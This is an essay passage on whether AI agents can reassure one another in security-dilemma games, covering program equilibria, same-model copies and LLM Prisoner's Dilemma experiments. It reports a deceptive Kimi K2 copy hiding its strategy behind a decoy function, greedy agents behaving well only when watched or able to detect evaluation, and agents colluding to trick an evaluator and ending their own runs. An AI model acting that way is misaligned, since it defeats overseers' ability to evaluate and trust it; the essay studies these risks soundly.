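An agent that doesn't want others to understand it can write a confusing program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each copy read its opponent's last program and rewrote its own, ten times. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceit, and some to deceive where it helped. One deceptive agent planned to hide a program that looked one move ahead behind a decoy function that resembled a simple rule,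 and told the programmer never to mention the look-ahead. But the deceptive agents didn't score much higher than the others.

The researchers then simulated evolution, in which types that earned above-average scores became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both types. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they came to rely on simple rules about past moves.

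The games were repeated, so ordinary tit-for-tat can explain much of the cooperation. All the agents had greedy payoffs, and each could see the other's full code. The study therefore shows that language models can read and write such programs, but not whether readable code would reassure two security seekers who meet only once.

### When the other agent is a copy

Two agents may run on the same underlying model, which would give each of them evidence about the other without any reading of code. Suppose that with probability r the opponent has the agent's own type because they share a design, and that otherwise its type is a random draw from a population in which a share t are security seekers. A security seeker's trust is then r + (1 − r)t, which is the same as

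t + r(1 − t).

If initial trust t is 0.3 and the correlation r is 0.5, trust rises to 0.65, above the threshold of 0.5. A correlation of about 0.29 would be enough to reach that threshold. If the threshold were 0.89, the correlation would have to be about 0.84.

A greedy agent can reason from its own type in the same way, and its estimate that the opponent is a security seeker falls to (1 − r)t, or 0.15. It expects fewer victims, so it has less reason to pose as a security seeker. This greatly widens the range of stakes that separate the types in Kydd's reassurance game, even when r is small. With t at 0.1 and r at 0, the stakes of the first round had to be between 0.20 and 0.25 of those of the second. With r at 0.2, a security seeker's trust is 0.28 and a greedy agent's is 0.08, and any stakes between 0.16 and 1.27 of those of the second round separate the types.

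But an agent's aims depend partly on its instructions. One copy of a model may act for a buyer and another for the seller, and neither can infer the other's instructions from the model they share. Chupilkin's copies of Sonnet, which never attacked each other in his basic game, all had the same instructions, so we can't tell from their record how high r would be if the instructions differed.

The similarity experiments in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measure the tendency of similar agents to make the same choice, not their ability to prove their aims. Nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after being told how similar their opponent was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score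 of 80, its highest rate, and never at higher scores.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, learning that the opponent has the same type is bad news, because that type is greedy. The models that cooperated mostly relied on a more controversial idea, that an agent which chooses to cooperate can expect a similar opponent to do the same. Some decision theorists reject this because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. A security seeker doesn't need to settle that dispute, since evidence that its opponent shares its type raises its trust by Bayes' rule.

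The evidence has to be real, though, and the models were poor judges of it. When told that the score came from coin tosses or rolls of a die, only two of the five models tested recognised it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100. Models that read each other's answers and reasoning on a difficult exam also judged themselves very similar, although their answers differed widely. If a security seeker believes that r is 0.5 when it is really zero, it calculates a trust of 0.65 and shows restraint. But 70 per cent of its opponents are greedy, so it can expect to lose 0.1, whereas it could have expected to gain 0.3 by attacking. A greedy agent that falsely claimed to be a relative would benefit from this mistake.

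### What remains hidden

A language model's code is mostly a vast table of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal the model's aims the way reading FairBot's code reveals its rule. Di Giovanni and Clifton warn that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in those numbers, so agents trained separately may not understand each other unless their developers coordinate.

An agent can get around this by handing the decision to a short program, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did. The opponent then has to read only the program, but it also needs to know that the program controls what the agent does. Di Giovanni and Clifton list verifying this as an unsolved practical problem. The problem doesn't arise in Tennenholtz's setting because a computer that both players trust runs both programs. That computer partly fills the role of the authority that states lack under anarchy. Agents that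 share such a computer have partly escaped the security dilemma, so their peace is weak evidence about whether rational actors can reassure one another without an enforcer.

If what others can see of an agent doesn't determine what it will do, a greedy agent can behave well whenever it knows that others are watching. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees, and neither player randomises, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, in which players can't read each other's programs. Two greedy agents will therefore attack each other, and two known security seekers can still end up in either peace or self-fulfilling fear.

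Testing an agent from outside can't rule out that it may behave differently on inputs the tester never tried. Testing therefore deters a greedy agent only if the agent can't distinguish a test from the real encounter, and Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the worry that AI systems can tell when someone is evaluating them. More transparency produced more cooperation in their simulations, but those used small programs instead of neural networks.

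Even a perfect inspection goes out of date, since an owner can update an agent or rewrite its instructions between meetings. Suppose an agent has proved it is a security seeker, but would have only a 30 per cent chance of remaining one after an alteration. If its opponent must be at least 50 per cent confident that it is a security seeker to show restraint, the opponent should continue to do so unless the chance of an alteration is above 71 per cent. If the opponent must be 89 per cent confident, a 16 per cent chance of an alteration is enough to end its restraint. A digital fingerprint of the agent's files would reveal a change but not whether it was hostile or harmless, so routine updates would keep destroying trust.

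Two AI agents can make hundreds of tiny exchanges in the time a diplomat needs for one, and the reassurance Kydd describes is easiest over a long series of small steps. But a fast attack may succeed before the victim can respond, which removes the protection of taking turns. Frequent contact also leads to more errors. If agents misread one message in a thousand and exchange ten thousand an hour, they will misread about ten an hour, and neither side may know which messages the other misread.

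Unlike governments, AI agents can let each other check a claim to have misread a move. If South were software, it could give North the program that read the move and a record of the message it received. North could then run the program on the message and see whether the error recurs. This would make the misperception public, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, public misperceptions between security seekers always end in peace. The check works only if South can't forge the record and the program gives the same reading each time. It doesn't work for messages sent through unrecorded channels.

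Developers may not want to give agents all these tools. Duclaux and colleagues study transparency mainly because agents that can trust one another can also collude against the people who supervise them, for instance when one model checks another's work. They cite reports on the recent incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Limiting what agents can learn about one another to prevent collusion will also make it harder for two security seekers to recognise each other.
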